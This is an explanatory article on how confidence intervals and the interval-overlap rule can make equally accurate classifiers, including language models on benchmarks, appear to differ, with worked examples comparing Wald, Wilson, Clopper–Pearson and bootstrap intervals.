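# How uncertainty intervals can make two equally accurate classifiers look different

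## Why two equally accurate classifiers get different scores

A classifier is a system whose answers can be marked right or wrong. Examples include a spam filter, a face matcher that decides whether two photographs show the same person, and a language model answering exam questions. People compare classifiers by running them on a test set, a collection of items with known correct answers, and counting the errors. The classifier with the fewest errors ranks first, and readers usually assume it is the best.

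A test set holds only a few of the items a classifier could face, so two classifiers that are equally accurate overall will almost always make different numbers of errors on it. Researchers therefore print a confidence interval around each score, a range meant to show how far luck could have moved it. These intervals can make equal classifiers look different if their width doesn't match the amount of luck involved or if readers compare them incorrectly.

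### The error rate that nobody sees

Mitchell (1997), in *Evaluating Hypotheses*, a set of lecture slides for a machine-learning textbook, distinguishes a classifier's true error rate from its observed error rate. The true error rate is the probability that the classifier gets an item wrong when the item is drawn at random from the population. The observed error rate, which Mitchell calls the sample error, is the share of items it gets wrong in one test set. Measuring the true rate would require testing every item in the population, so in practice people work from the observed rate. Accuracy is one minus the error rate, and the arithmetic below applies to it unchanged.

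The population for a spam filter is all the mail that will arrive, but for a language model it is harder to picture. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes treating the questions in a test as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of questions, so that the score estimates an underlying skill. This is an idealisation. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks (published test sets with scoring rules) and found that only 17.1% used any random sampling to choose their items. They give the example of a benchmark that borrows questions from a mathematics exam sat without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so the score would not predict performance on large numbers. A confidence interval cannot correct this, because it measures only the variation due to random sampling and is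 calculated on the assumption that the sample came from the right population.

Someone might also care only about the questions in the test. In *New Report* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls performance on those questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they must allow for the choice of questions, and NIST notes that some pairs of language models differ significantly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalized accuracy. A claim that one classifier is better than another is nearly always about the wider population, so the true error rate here means the error rate across that population.

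### The standard error and the simple interval

How far does an observed error rate usually stray from the true one? Suppose a classifier's true error rate is p. On one randomly drawn item it makes one error with probability p and none otherwise, and the variance of that result is p(1 − p). If the n items in the test set are independent, the variances add up to np(1 − p) for the total count of errors. Dividing the count by n to get a rate divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one:

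SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A classifier with a true error rate of 10% will make 100 errors on average on a test set of 1,000 items. The standard error of its measured error rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points, so about two times in three it will make between 90 and 110 errors.

When the expected number of errors is large enough, the observed rate follows a bell-shaped normal curve around the true rate, and 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. In 95% of samples, then, the observed rate lands within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. Turned round, this means that in those same samples the truth lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. That gives the simple 95% interval:

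observed error rate ± 1.96 × SE

Since the true error rate p is unknown, the analyst uses the observed rate in the standard error formula. A classifier that makes 92 errors on 1,000 items gets an interval of 9.2% ± 1.8 points, or roughly 7.4% to 11.0%.

The width depends heavily on the number of items. For a true error rate of 10%:

| Items in the test set | Standard error (points) | Simple 95% interval (points) | Typical gap between two equal classifiers (standard deviation, points) |
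|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.00 | ± 5.9 | 4.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | ± 1.9 | 1.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | ± 0.6 | 0.42 |
| 100,000 | 0.09 | ± 0.2 | 0.13 |

Because n sits under a square root, halving the interval takes four times as many items.

This interval is commonly used. *QuantEval* (2026), a benchmark of financial reasoning, applies it to sections of 660 and 855 questions, gets roughly ±2 to 4 points, and cites this as the reason for not ranking models a few points apart. The public leaderboard of *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents on 100 programming tasks, also shows each score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, to indicate how much it would change on "a different but equally reasonable set of tasks".

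### What "95%" promises

The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the method used to compute it. If people repeatedly compute 95% intervals in valid applications, on average 95% of them will contain the true value, though any single interval either contains it or does not. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) traces this interpretation to Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals.

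The stated figure is the nominal coverage. The actual coverage is the share of samples in which the interval contains the true value, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose a mistake cuts every interval to half its proper width. The intervals are still labeled 95%, but they contain the true value in only about 67% of samples. This shortfall is called undercoverage. Analysts cannot see it in the printed interval, but they can find it by simulation, where they set the true rate themselves, or by checking whether the data satisfy the assumptions behind the formula.

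Even a correct interval is easy to misread. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, nearly all of them students, researchers or clinicians. In one of them, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% interval, and only about 2% marked all six as false. Later critics objected to the questionnaire's wording, so the 2% may be too low, but the other studies in the review also found widespread misreading.

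When researchers repeat a study, Greenland and colleagues put the chance that the new result falls inside the old 95% interval at 83%, not the 95% that many researchers mistakenly expect. The interval accounts for the sampling error in one score, but the difference between two scores includes the sampling error in both, and the variances add. A classifier tested again on a fresh sample of the same size will therefore score outside its earlier interval about one time in six.

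### Two classifiers, both wrong 10% of the time

Suppose classifiers A and B both have a true error rate of exactly 10%, and each is tested on its own 1,000 items. Each score has a standard error of 0.95 points. The variance of the gap is the sum of the two variances, so the gap has a standard deviation of √(0.95² + 0.95²), or 1.34 points. Under a normal approximation, the gap is at least 1 point in about 46% of such tests, or nearer 48% after allowing for errors coming in whole numbers. It is at least 2 points in about 14%. The two scores match exactly only about 3% of the time. Otherwise one classifier leads, and it is equally likely to be A or B.

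Many published rankings depend on gaps of this size. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) analysed a snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task test of coding models, in which two models shared the lead at 79.2%. The formula above gives that score a standard error of about 1.8 points, while the record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025 by a median of 0.8 points. All the models face the same tasks, which makes the gaps between them less noisy than separate test sets would. Even so, when Xu and colleagues redrew the tasks thousands of times and ranked the models again, they could not separate 13 of the 173 models from the top. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found similar uncertainty in leaderboards where a language model grades the answers. On a ten-model board, the gaps between four to six of the nine neighbouring pairs were indistinguishable from noise, mostly because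 of which prompts happened to be in the test. That count applies to those models on those benchmarks, and a board with more widely spaced models would have fewer indistinguishable pairs.

Most readers aren't warned that equally accurate classifiers can get different scores. Miller describes the usual practice as "highest number is best", with the top score in bold and often no test of whether the lead is more than chance. In Bean and colleagues' review, 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

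### Testing the gap

A statistical test of the gap starts from the null hypothesis that the two true error rates are equal. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis and the method's other assumptions are true. Suppose A makes 92 errors and B makes 108. The gap is 1.6 points, which is 1.19 times its estimated standard error of 1.34 points, and the p-value is about 0.23. Equally accurate classifiers would produce a gap at least this large in nearly a quarter of tests.

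The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, though people often read it that way. In this example, the null hypothesis is true by construction, so its probability is 1, but the p-value is 0.23. Another draw of items might have given a p-value of 0.9 or 0.03.

By convention, analysts call a difference "statistically significant" when the p-value is at or below 0.05, which for these two classifiers means a gap of about 2.6 points or more. Gaps that large turn up in 5% of tests even though A and B have the same true error rate, and each one is a false positive, or Type I error. The 5% is how often the procedure makes this error over many tests of equal classifiers, when all its assumptions hold. It is not the probability that a particular finding that A beats B is wrong, since in this example every such finding is wrong.

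An interval for the gap can lead to the same verdict. Here it is 1.6 ± 2.6 points, or about −1.0 to 4.2, which includes zero, so the data are compatible with a tie. With the same 200 errors, the analyst whose intervals are half as wide as they should be would get an interval from 0.3 to 2.9. Because that interval excludes zero, the analyst would conclude that A is better.

A comparison flips when its result changes with the sample or the interval method. Here the true ranking is a tie, so any declared winner is an error. With a fresh 1,000 items for each classifier, B could lead by the same 1.6 points, and the over-narrow method would then support the opposite conclusion just as strongly. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (Fogliato, Patil and Perona, 2023) shows the effect of the method by simulating two face-verification algorithms that each wrongly accept a non-matching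 pair exactly 10% of the time. Three of six interval methods applied to the same data suggested that one algorithm was worse.

### Two ways to be wrong about a tie

Finding a difference between two equally accurate classifiers is a more noticeable mistake than missing a real difference, because it leads people to name a winner, publicize the result and perhaps buy the winning classifier. Intervals that are too narrow make this mistake more common, as do some rules for comparing intervals.

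The opposite mistake is to treat an uninformative result as proof that two classifiers are equal. If one classifier has a true error rate of 10% and another has 5%, a test on 100 items each will find a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. An analyst who reports "no difference" the rest of the time is wrong, because the test set was too small to detect the gap reliably.

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients after a calculation had called for 1,800. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their 95% interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. When a p-value is above 0.05, as Greenland and colleagues explain, "no difference" is only one of many hypotheses that fit the data, and it is not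 the best-fitting one unless the observed gap is exactly zero. Showing that two classifiers are equal for practical purposes requires a different kind of test, which checks whether the whole interval for the gap lies within a margin fixed in advance.

The way results are presented affects how often readers make this mistake. Lytsy and colleagues report experiments in which 39% of Australian university students took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw it as a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval. With an interval, readers can at least see from its width that a gap of zero and a gap of several points are both still possible.

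## Judging two classifiers by whether their intervals overlap

Leaderboards usually print an interval for each classifier but none for the difference between two classifiers. Readers who want to know whether A beats B therefore tend to check whether their intervals overlap. Under this overlap rule, two classifiers count as different if and only if their intervals do not overlap.

Armstrong and Poirier (2025), in *Decoupling Visualization and Testing when Presenting Confidence Intervals*, trace the literature on judging differences by whether intervals overlap back to 1936. In 2001 the statisticians Schenker and Gentleman found more than 60 articles in health-science journals that used or recommended this rule, according to Radean, in *The Significance of Differences Interval*. Researchers who test language models use it too. *XREPOTEST* (2026), a benchmark in which 14 models write tests for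 software, counts a model as distinguishable from the runner-up when their intervals do not overlap. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) applies the rule to models' estimated ability on mathematics problems.

With correct intervals, the overlap rule rarely produces a false winner, but it misses many real differences. If the intervals are too narrow, false winners become more common.

### The gap the rule requires

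Each side of a simple 95% interval, called an arm, is 1.96 standard errors long. Two intervals separate when the gap between the scores is larger than the two facing arms put together:

gap > 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B)

For independent scores, a direct test of the gap requires only

gap > 1.96 × √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

The overlap rule always has the higher threshold, because (SE_A + SE_B)² exceeds SE_A² + SE_B² by 2 × SE_A × SE_B. So if two correct 95% intervals do not overlap, the difference is always significant at the 5% level. *Latency-Response Theory Model* cites this inequality to justify using the rule.

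Two classifiers' error rates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. Suppose A makes 85 errors on 1,000 items and B makes 115 on another 1,000. A's interval runs from 6.8% to 10.2% and overlaps B's, which runs from 9.5% to 13.5%. But the gap of 3.0 points is 2.24 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of 0.025. With error rates near 10% and 1,000 items each, the gap must be about 3.7 points for the intervals not to overlap, but only about 2.6 points for a direct test of the difference to be significant.

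To find the rule's false positive rate, suppose the two true error rates are equal and so are the two standard errors. The rule then requires a gap of 3.92 standard errors. The gap has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, standard errors, so the threshold lies 3.92/1.41 = 2.77 standard deviations from zero. The chance of a gap that large in either direction is

2(1 − Φ(2.77)) ≈ 0.6%

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below x standard deviations above its centre. The rule produces a false winner in about one comparison in 180, compared with one in 20 for the direct test.

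*Visual tests using several safe confidence intervals* (Mathieu, 2025) gives a cruder limit that does not assume normal distributions or independent samples. If the true rates are equal and the intervals do not overlap, at least one interval must have missed the shared true rate. The false positive rate therefore cannot exceed the sum of the two miss rates, which is 10% for a pair of valid 95% intervals. The actual rate is much lower for independent samples because the gap between the two scores must exceed their combined margins of error, which usually requires the scores to err in opposite directions.

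The 0.6% figure also depends on the two intervals being equally wide. If one is twice as wide as the other, the rate rises to 0.9%, and if it is ten times as wide, the rate is 3.2%. The rate approaches 5% as the narrower interval shrinks towards a point, because the rule then amounts to checking whether the wide interval contains that point.

A real difference between two classifiers may be tiny. Radean notes that two estimates can be practically the same even when their intervals do not overlap. For example, error rates of 10.0% and 10.4%, each measured on 100,000 items, have separate intervals.

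### The rule in simulations

Simulations agree closely with this arithmetic. Payton, Greenstone and Schenker (2003), in *Overlapping confidence intervals or standard error intervals*, used algebra and simulation to show that if two estimates are called different only when their 95% intervals don't overlap, the false positive rate is below 1% when the standard errors are similar. MacGregor-Fors and Payton (2013), in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, extended the work to the asymmetric intervals that ecologists use for animal densities. For each scenario, they drew 10,000 pairs of samples from the same population and counted how often the two intervals overlapped. In a typical scenario, 95% intervals overlapped 99.5% of the time and 84% intervals about 95%.

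Wheeler, Park and Bailer (2006), in *Comparing Median Lethal Concentration Values Using Confidence Interval Overlap or Ratio Tests*, measured how much this caution reduces the overlap rule's ability to detect real differences. Some toxicologists had been using the rule for a common comparison in their field, between the concentrations of a substance that kill half of each of two groups of animals. In 2,000 simulated experiments per setting, the rule gave false positives 0.4% to 0.5% of the time, compared with 3.5% to 4.4% for a direct test. When there was a real difference that the direct test detected about 80% of the time, the overlap rule detected it only about 50% of the time.

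The thresholds above predict almost the same loss of power. When the true gap is 2.80 standard deviations of the measured gap, a direct test has 80% power and the overlap rule, with its threshold at 2.77, has 51%. To have an even chance of detecting a gap, the overlap rule needs it to be 41% larger than the direct test does, close to the figure of about 40% that Wheeler and colleagues found. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of items, the overlap rule needs twice as many test items for an even chance of detecting the same difference.

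### Reading overlap by eye

Someone with only a chart can estimate the p-value from how much the intervals overlap. Cumming (2008), in *Inference by eye*, measures overlap as a fraction of the average length of the two facing arms and gives approximate benchmarks for independent 95% intervals. The last column here applies the normal formula to intervals of equal width.

| What the chart shows | Cumming's benchmark for p | p for equal widths |
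|---|---|---|
| Overlap of one full arm | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| Overlap of half an arm | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Intervals just touch | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Gap of half an arm | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

The benchmarks are slightly conservative. At a p-value of exactly 0.05, two equal intervals overlap by 2 − √2, or 0.59, of an arm. Cumming checked the half-arm and touching benchmarks on pairs of proportions, such as error rates, with samples from 2 to 100,000 items. When the intervals just touched, the p-value was nearly always between 0.004 and 0.01. The benchmarks became unreliable when one facing arm was more than about twice as long as the other.

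Another option is to shorten the intervals so that they just touch when the p-value is 0.05. If the standard errors are equal, each arm must be 1.96/√2 = 1.39 standard errors long, which gives an 83.4% interval. This is why people often advise plotting 83% or 84% intervals. In the example with 85 and 115 errors, the 84% intervals run from about 7.3% to 9.7% and from 10.1% to 12.9%. They do not overlap, which agrees with the direct test.

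Cumming warns that readers will mistake shorter intervals for 95% intervals and so overestimate the precision of each score. The 83.4% figure also assumes independent scores with equal standard errors, and Radean criticises political scientists for using it where neither condition holds. In a study of partisan bias that Armstrong and Poirier re-examined, 84% intervals would give false positive rates between 4.7% and 7.9%, depending on which pair of estimates is compared.

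Armstrong and Poirier suggest first testing every pair directly, then choosing an interval level at which the overlaps match the test results. In their study, overlaps of 95% intervals disagreed with the tests for seven of 30 pairs, while any level from 81.7% to 86.3% matched them all. The chart then only displays the test results, so its false positive rate depends on how well the analyst did the tests.

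### When the intervals are too narrow

So far we have assumed that each interval has the correct width. In practice, intervals are often too narrow, for instance because the classifiers make few errors, the test items are related, or the formula omits the effect of retraining. Let the width ratio r be the reported width divided by the width that would give 95% coverage. If r is 0.5, the true variance is four times what the analyst assumed, as if a test set of 1,000 items held only 250 independent ones.

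If both intervals have the same r and the same true standard error, each arm is 1.96r standard errors long. The threshold of the overlap rule falls from 2.77 to 2.77r standard deviations of the gap, and its false positive rate becomes

2(1 − Φ(2.77r))

A direct test that uses the same faulty standard errors has a threshold of 1.96r instead of 1.96, so its false positive rate is

2(1 − Φ(1.96r))

This second formula also gives the probability that a single interval misses the true value, which happens when the interval's score lies more than 1.96r standard errors from that value.

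| Width ratio r | Actual coverage of each "95%" interval | False positives, overlap rule | False positives, direct test with the same standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.6% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 88% | 2.7% | 12% |
| 0.71 (1/√2) | 83% | 5% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 17% | 33% |
| 0.33 | 48% | 36% | 52% |

The overlap rule tolerates a good deal of error in the intervals. Its false positive rate exceeds 5% only when r drops below 0.71, which means actual coverage is below about 83%. This is the same 83% as in the advice about shorter intervals, because a "95%" interval with 83% coverage is a mislabeled 83% interval. Applying the overlap rule to such intervals is therefore equivalent to running a 5% test.

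Below that point, false winners quickly become more common. At r = 0.5, the rule picks a winner in about a sixth of comparisons between equal classifiers, and at r = 0.33, in more than a third. Separate intervals are therefore not always a safe sign of a real difference.

Statisticians commonly advise replacing the overlap rule with a direct test, which is sound advice when the standard errors are right. When the standard errors are too small, the overlap rule's extra caution partly makes up for this, and a direct test removes that caution. In the table, switching to the direct test at r = 0.5 raises the false positive rate from 17% to 33%. Switching from 95% to 84% intervals has the same effect, because with equal widths it reproduces the direct test.

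In the earlier example, where A made 92 errors and B made 108, intervals of half the proper width run from 8.3% to 10.1% for A and from 9.8% to 11.8% for B. They overlap, so the overlap rule correctly shows no winner, whereas the direct test with the same halved standard errors gave A as the winner. The analyst has to correct the standard errors before testing the gap in error rates.

How much this matters for a published claim depends on the gap between the two scores. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) presents non-overlapping intervals as confirmation that differences between stronger and weaker language models are significant. In one of its tests, two models scored 51.0% and 71.3%, a gap of 20.3 points. The part of the lower interval above its score and the part of the higher interval below its score add up to 4.8 points, so the intervals could be four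 times as wide and still not overlap. Intervals that barely separate would overlap if they were slightly wider.

### When both classifiers answer the same items

The calculations so far assume that the two scores are independent, which would require separate test sets. Most benchmarks give every classifier the same items, and classifiers tend to fail on the same hard ones, so their scores are positively correlated. A sample with many hard items lowers both. Cumming says that overlap should not be used to assess a difference in this case, because separate intervals give no information about the correlation.

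Radean's formula for the standard deviation of the gap includes the correlation, ρ:

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

With equal standard errors this comes to √(1 − ρ) times its value for independent scores. The arms of the intervals stay the same length, so the threshold becomes 2.77r/√(1 − ρ) standard deviations, and the false positive rate of the overlap rule is

2(1 − Φ(2.77r/√(1 − ρ)))

Suppose A and B each make 100 errors on the same 1,000 items and share 55 of them, which gives a correlation of 0.5. With correct intervals, the overlap rule would produce a false winner about once in 11,000 comparisons. With intervals half the proper width, it would do so 5% of the time, because the effects of ignoring the correlation and underestimating the standard errors happen to cancel. At a correlation of 0.33, the rate is about 20%.

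Checking whether intervals overlap loses even more power when the two estimates are positively correlated. In the *Supplementary Information* to their article, Armstrong and Poirier calculate how far the 95% intervals of two significantly different estimates can overlap. With equal standard errors, the overlap can reach nearly half the length of an interval at a correlation of 0.5, and can exceed 80% at 0.95. A paired test compares the classifiers item by item, so it accounts for this correlation, which the separate intervals leave out. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* used paired comparisons to sort its coding agents into four tiers, and describes them as much sharper than the overlapping intervals suggest.

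On some leaderboards, the overlap rule and paired tests give similar answers. *AusClinBench* (2026) tested 28 language models on Australian clinical policy, with about 136 scored items each. The overlap rule separated 155 of the 378 pairs of models, and paired tests separated 154. But the paired tests were corrected for the number of comparisons, so the last pair to qualify needed a p-value of roughly 0.0002. The overlap rule is about that strict when scores have a correlation of 0.4, which would explain the match. Without the correction, or with only two models to compare, the paired test would require much weaker evidence than the overlap rule to separate a pair.

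### Why overlapping intervals do not show a tie

Readers tend to treat overlapping intervals as evidence that the classifiers are equal. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, draws a line at the lower end of the leader's interval and describes the models that reach it as "statistically indistinguishable" from the leader. This can be wrong, because intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant, as in the example with 85 and 115 errors.

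Overlap is even less informative when the test set is small. In the earlier example, where the true error rates are 5% and 10% and each classifier is tested on 100 items, the simple 95% intervals overlap in about nine tests out of ten.

Overlap also does not behave like equality when there are more than two classifiers, because A's interval can overlap B's and B's can overlap C's while A's and C's do not overlap. Arena, a public leaderboard of language models, handles this by giving each model a range of possible ranks. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, and its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the lower end of its interval. Arena calls two models tied if their ranges of ranks overlap, which can happen even when their intervals do not. For example, if A's interval lies above C's and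 two other models' intervals overlap both, A could rank anywhere from first to third while C's best rank could be second.

Experienced researchers also misread overlap. In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005), 473 published researchers in psychology, neuroscience and medicine adjusted a chart until they judged two averages to be just significantly different. Many had what the study calls "severe misconceptions" about how error bars relate to significance. Fisher's 2026 editorial in the journal Ecology and Evolution, *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, still warns authors that overlapping intervals do not mean that two populations are the same.

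Mathieu's procedure keeps collecting data until it reaches a decision. It accepts a tie only if the two intervals overlap and together span a range no wider than a difference fixed in advance. If both intervals contain their true values, the true gap cannot be larger than that range. Accepting any overlap as a tie would usually stop the procedure too early, because intervals nearly always overlap when there are few items.

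The same condition applies to simple intervals. For the classifiers with 92 and 108 errors on 1,000 items each, the two intervals together span 5.3 points, from 7.4% to 12.7%, which is too wide to support a claim that the classifiers' error rates are within 2 points of each other. With 10,000 items each and error rates of 9.9% and 10.1%, the combined range would be only 1.4 points, narrow enough to support the claim.

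## Intervals for rare errors

An interval can be too narrow when the classifier makes few errors. The simple interval, called the Wald interval, takes its width from the observed error rate. A classifier that gets lucky on a test therefore has both a low measured error rate and a narrow interval around it. If it makes no errors, the estimated standard error is √(0 × 1/n), or zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which would mean that the classifier never fails. This happens whether the test has 20 items or 20,000.

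The chance that a classifier with true error rate p makes no errors on n test items is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this is close to e^(−np), which depends only on np, the expected number of errors. A classifier that makes two errors on average will make none in about 13.5% of tests, whether its true error rate is 1% on 200 items or 0.1% on 2,000. A classifier can therefore make no errors even on a large test set if its error rate is low enough, as it often is in face verification.

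### How the coverage swings

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, 2001) calculated the actual coverage of the Wald interval from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of errors. For any fixed number of items, coverage falls to zero as the true error rate approaches zero. Coverage can also drop abruptly when a single item is added. With a true error rate of 0.5%, the coverage of a 95% interval climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 items, then drops to 79.2% at 592. It recovers to 94.8% at 953 items, then drops to 85.2% at 954.

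The jumps occur because errors come in whole numbers. When a classifier makes one error on n items, the upper end of its Wald interval is about 2.96/n. This is just above the true error rate of 0.5% at 591 items and just below it at 592, so the interval contains the true rate at 591 items but not at 592. The classifier makes exactly one error in about 15.3% of tests of this size, so the share of intervals that contain the true rate drops by about 15.3 percentage points. The same thing happens to the intervals for two errors at 954 items.

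Coverage also swings at ordinary error rates, though by less. With 100 items, coverage is 95.2% if the true rate is 10.6% and 91.1% if the true rate is 10.7%. Even at a true rate of 50%, where the normal curve fits best, coverage is 95.1% with 17 items and 91.9% with 40.

Textbooks often allow the Wald interval when the expected number of errors is at least five, or at least ten. Analysts cannot check this condition, because the expected number depends on the unknown true error rate. Brown and colleagues found that even when the condition is met, coverage on large test sets can be as low as 87% with the threshold of five and 90.5% with the threshold of ten.

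### The Wilson interval

The Wald interval uses one standard error, computed from the observed rate. Edwin Wilson proposed a different approach in 1927: go through every candidate value of the true error rate and use the standard error that the candidate itself implies. A candidate p stays in the interval if the observed rate p̂ is within z = 1.96 of those standard errors:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n)

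Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the Wilson interval:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

If a classifier makes no errors on 200 items, the 95% Wilson interval for its error rate includes 1%, because the observed rate of zero is 1.42 standard errors below 1%, within the cutoff of 1.96. The interval excludes 3%, which is 2.49 standard errors above zero. In both cases, the standard error is calculated from the candidate rate. When p̂ = 0, the upper end of the interval is z²/(n + z²), which here is 3.84/203.84, or 1.9%.

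The midpoint of the Wilson interval is the error rate the classifier would have with z²/2, or 1.92, more errors and 1.92 more correct answers. This pulls the interval towards 50%, which matters a lot when there are few errors and hardly at all when there are many. On large test sets with at least five expected errors, the Wilson interval's coverage never falls below about 93.6%.

The Wilson interval can miss the true error rate too often when that rate is extremely low. When a classifier makes one error on n items, the lower end of the interval is about 0.18/n, or 0.09% for 200 items. If the true rate is just below that, every test with any errors gives an interval that misses it, and coverage drops to about 83.8%. Brown and colleagues suggest using a smaller lower end when there are only one, two or three errors.

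### Three other intervals

The Agresti–Coull interval adds the same 1.92 errors and 1.92 correct answers, often rounded to two of each, and then applies the Wald formula to the new totals, which is easy to do by hand. It is never shorter than the Wilson interval, and its coverage is well above 95% when errors are rare. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, found that it was on average the longest of the intervals they compared. The other three alternatives in that study were shorter than the Wald interval except at true rates near 0 or 1, so the Wald interval's low coverage at moderate error rates is mainly due to its centre being in the wrong place.

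The Clopper–Pearson interval uses binomial probabilities without a normal approximation. Its upper end is the true error rate at which the chance of making the observed number of errors or fewer is 2.5%. Its lower end is the rate at which the chance of making that number or more is 2.5%. For no errors on 200 items, solving (1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.025 gives an upper end of 1.8%. The interval's coverage is never below 95% but can be far above it.

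The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a standard prior distribution for the true error rate, Beta(½, ½), updates it with the test results, and takes the middle 95% of the updated distribution. The interval always lies within the Clopper–Pearson interval, and its average coverage is very close to 95% even on small test sets. Computing it requires software. Its upper end is rather low when there are zero errors, so a modified version uses the Clopper–Pearson value in that case.

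The table shows each method applied to 200 items. The last column gives each method's coverage for a classifier with a true error rate of 1%, calculated from exact binomial probabilities.

| Method | 95% interval for 0 errors | 95% interval for 4 errors | Coverage at a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | 0.1% to 3.9% | 86.5% |
| Wilson | 0% to 1.9% | 0.8% to 5.0% | 94.8% |
| Agresti–Coull | 0% to 2.3% | 0.6% to 5.2% | 98.4% |
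| Jeffreys | 0% to 1.2% | 0.7% to 4.7% | 98.4% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 1.8% | 0.5% to 5.0% | 98.4% |

Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40 items. For larger samples, they consider the Wilson, Jeffreys and Agresti–Coull intervals comparable and prefer Agresti–Coull because it is simplest. In a comment printed with the article, Agresti and Coull prefer the Wilson interval for statistical practice and keep their own for teaching.

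Other commentators disputed what "95%" should mean. Brown and colleagues call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative". Corcoran and Mehta replied that when coverage cannot be exactly 95%, too much is better than too little, and Casella also wanted at least 95%. They favour a refined exact interval that guarantees this and is shorter than Clopper–Pearson. Brown and colleagues argue in their rejoinder that most statistical models are approximations anyway, so a 95% interval should cover the truth about 95% of the time. They add that the guaranteed intervals can be 8% to 10% longer than their recommended ones.

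For comparing two classifiers, this choice matters less than avoiding the Wald interval. The overlap rule tolerates coverage down to about 83%, and the Wilson interval's worst-case coverage is slightly higher. Guaranteed coverage matters more when someone uses a single interval to claim that an error rate is below some limit.

### Two classifiers, both wrong 1% of the time

Suppose two classifiers both have a true error rate of 1%, and each is tested on its own 200 items. Each makes two errors on average. The chance that a given classifier makes none is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13.4%, and the chance that it makes four or more is 14.2%. Either classifier could be the one with no errors, so the chance that one makes none and the other makes at least four is 2 × 0.134 × 0.142, or 3.8%.

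In all of those tests, the two Wald intervals do not overlap. If A makes no errors and B makes four, A's interval is just 0% and B's runs from 0.06% to 3.9%. B needs at least four errors for the intervals to be separate, because the Wald interval for three errors extends below zero. Almost all the false winners come from this pattern, so the overlap rule has a false positive rate of about 3.8%, more than six times the 0.6% it would have with correct intervals of equal width.

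A's Wilson interval runs from 0% to 1.9% and B's from 0.8% to 5.0%. They overlap, so the rule correctly shows no winner. B would need at least eight errors for its interval to separate from A's. With these two classifiers, Wilson intervals produce a false winner in only about 0.03% of tests.

Wald standard errors are less misleading in a direct test of the gap. In this example the gap of 2 points is 2.02 times its estimated standard error, so the test also leads to the wrong conclusion that A is better. But over all possible results for these two classifiers, the test finds a significant difference about 4% of the time, close to the nominal 5%. Brown and colleagues note that the Wald interval is less problematic for a difference between two proportions than for a single one. The overlap rule is usually stricter than the direct test, but here it is almost as lenient because A's interval is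 a single point. A reader who looks only at A's interval is worse off, because it excludes A's true error rate.

### Why the bootstrap does not help

Many analysts use the bootstrap instead of a formula. They draw a new test set of the same size from the original items, with replacement, so some items appear several times and others not at all. They compute the error rate on the new set and repeat this thousands of times. The ordinary version, the percentile bootstrap, takes the middle 95% of these error rates as the interval. Xu and colleagues resampled tasks this way to rank coding models. The method is reliable there because the leading models failed about 100 of the 500 tasks.

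The bootstrap can only reuse errors the classifier made on the original test set, so if there were none, every redrawn set also has none and the interval is again 0% to 0%. With three errors among 200 items, about 4.9% of the redrawn sets contain no errors, which is enough for the interval to reach zero. With four errors only 1.8% do, and the interval runs from 0.5% to 4.0%. As with the Wald interval, the lower limit is above zero only when there are at least four errors, so in the example above the bootstrap would separate A from B in the same 3.8% of tests. More redraws would not change this, because they add no information about items outside the test set.

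### Coverage in medical imaging

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, measured how well several interval methods work on realistic data. For classification, they used 19 trained models on each of 12 tasks, such as sorting skin images or chest X-rays. For each of the 228 combinations of model and task, they fitted a smooth distribution to the model's raw outputs and treated it as the true population, so they knew the true accuracy. They then drew 10,000 artificial test sets at each of nine sizes from 10 to 250 images and counted how often each method's interval contained the true accuracy.

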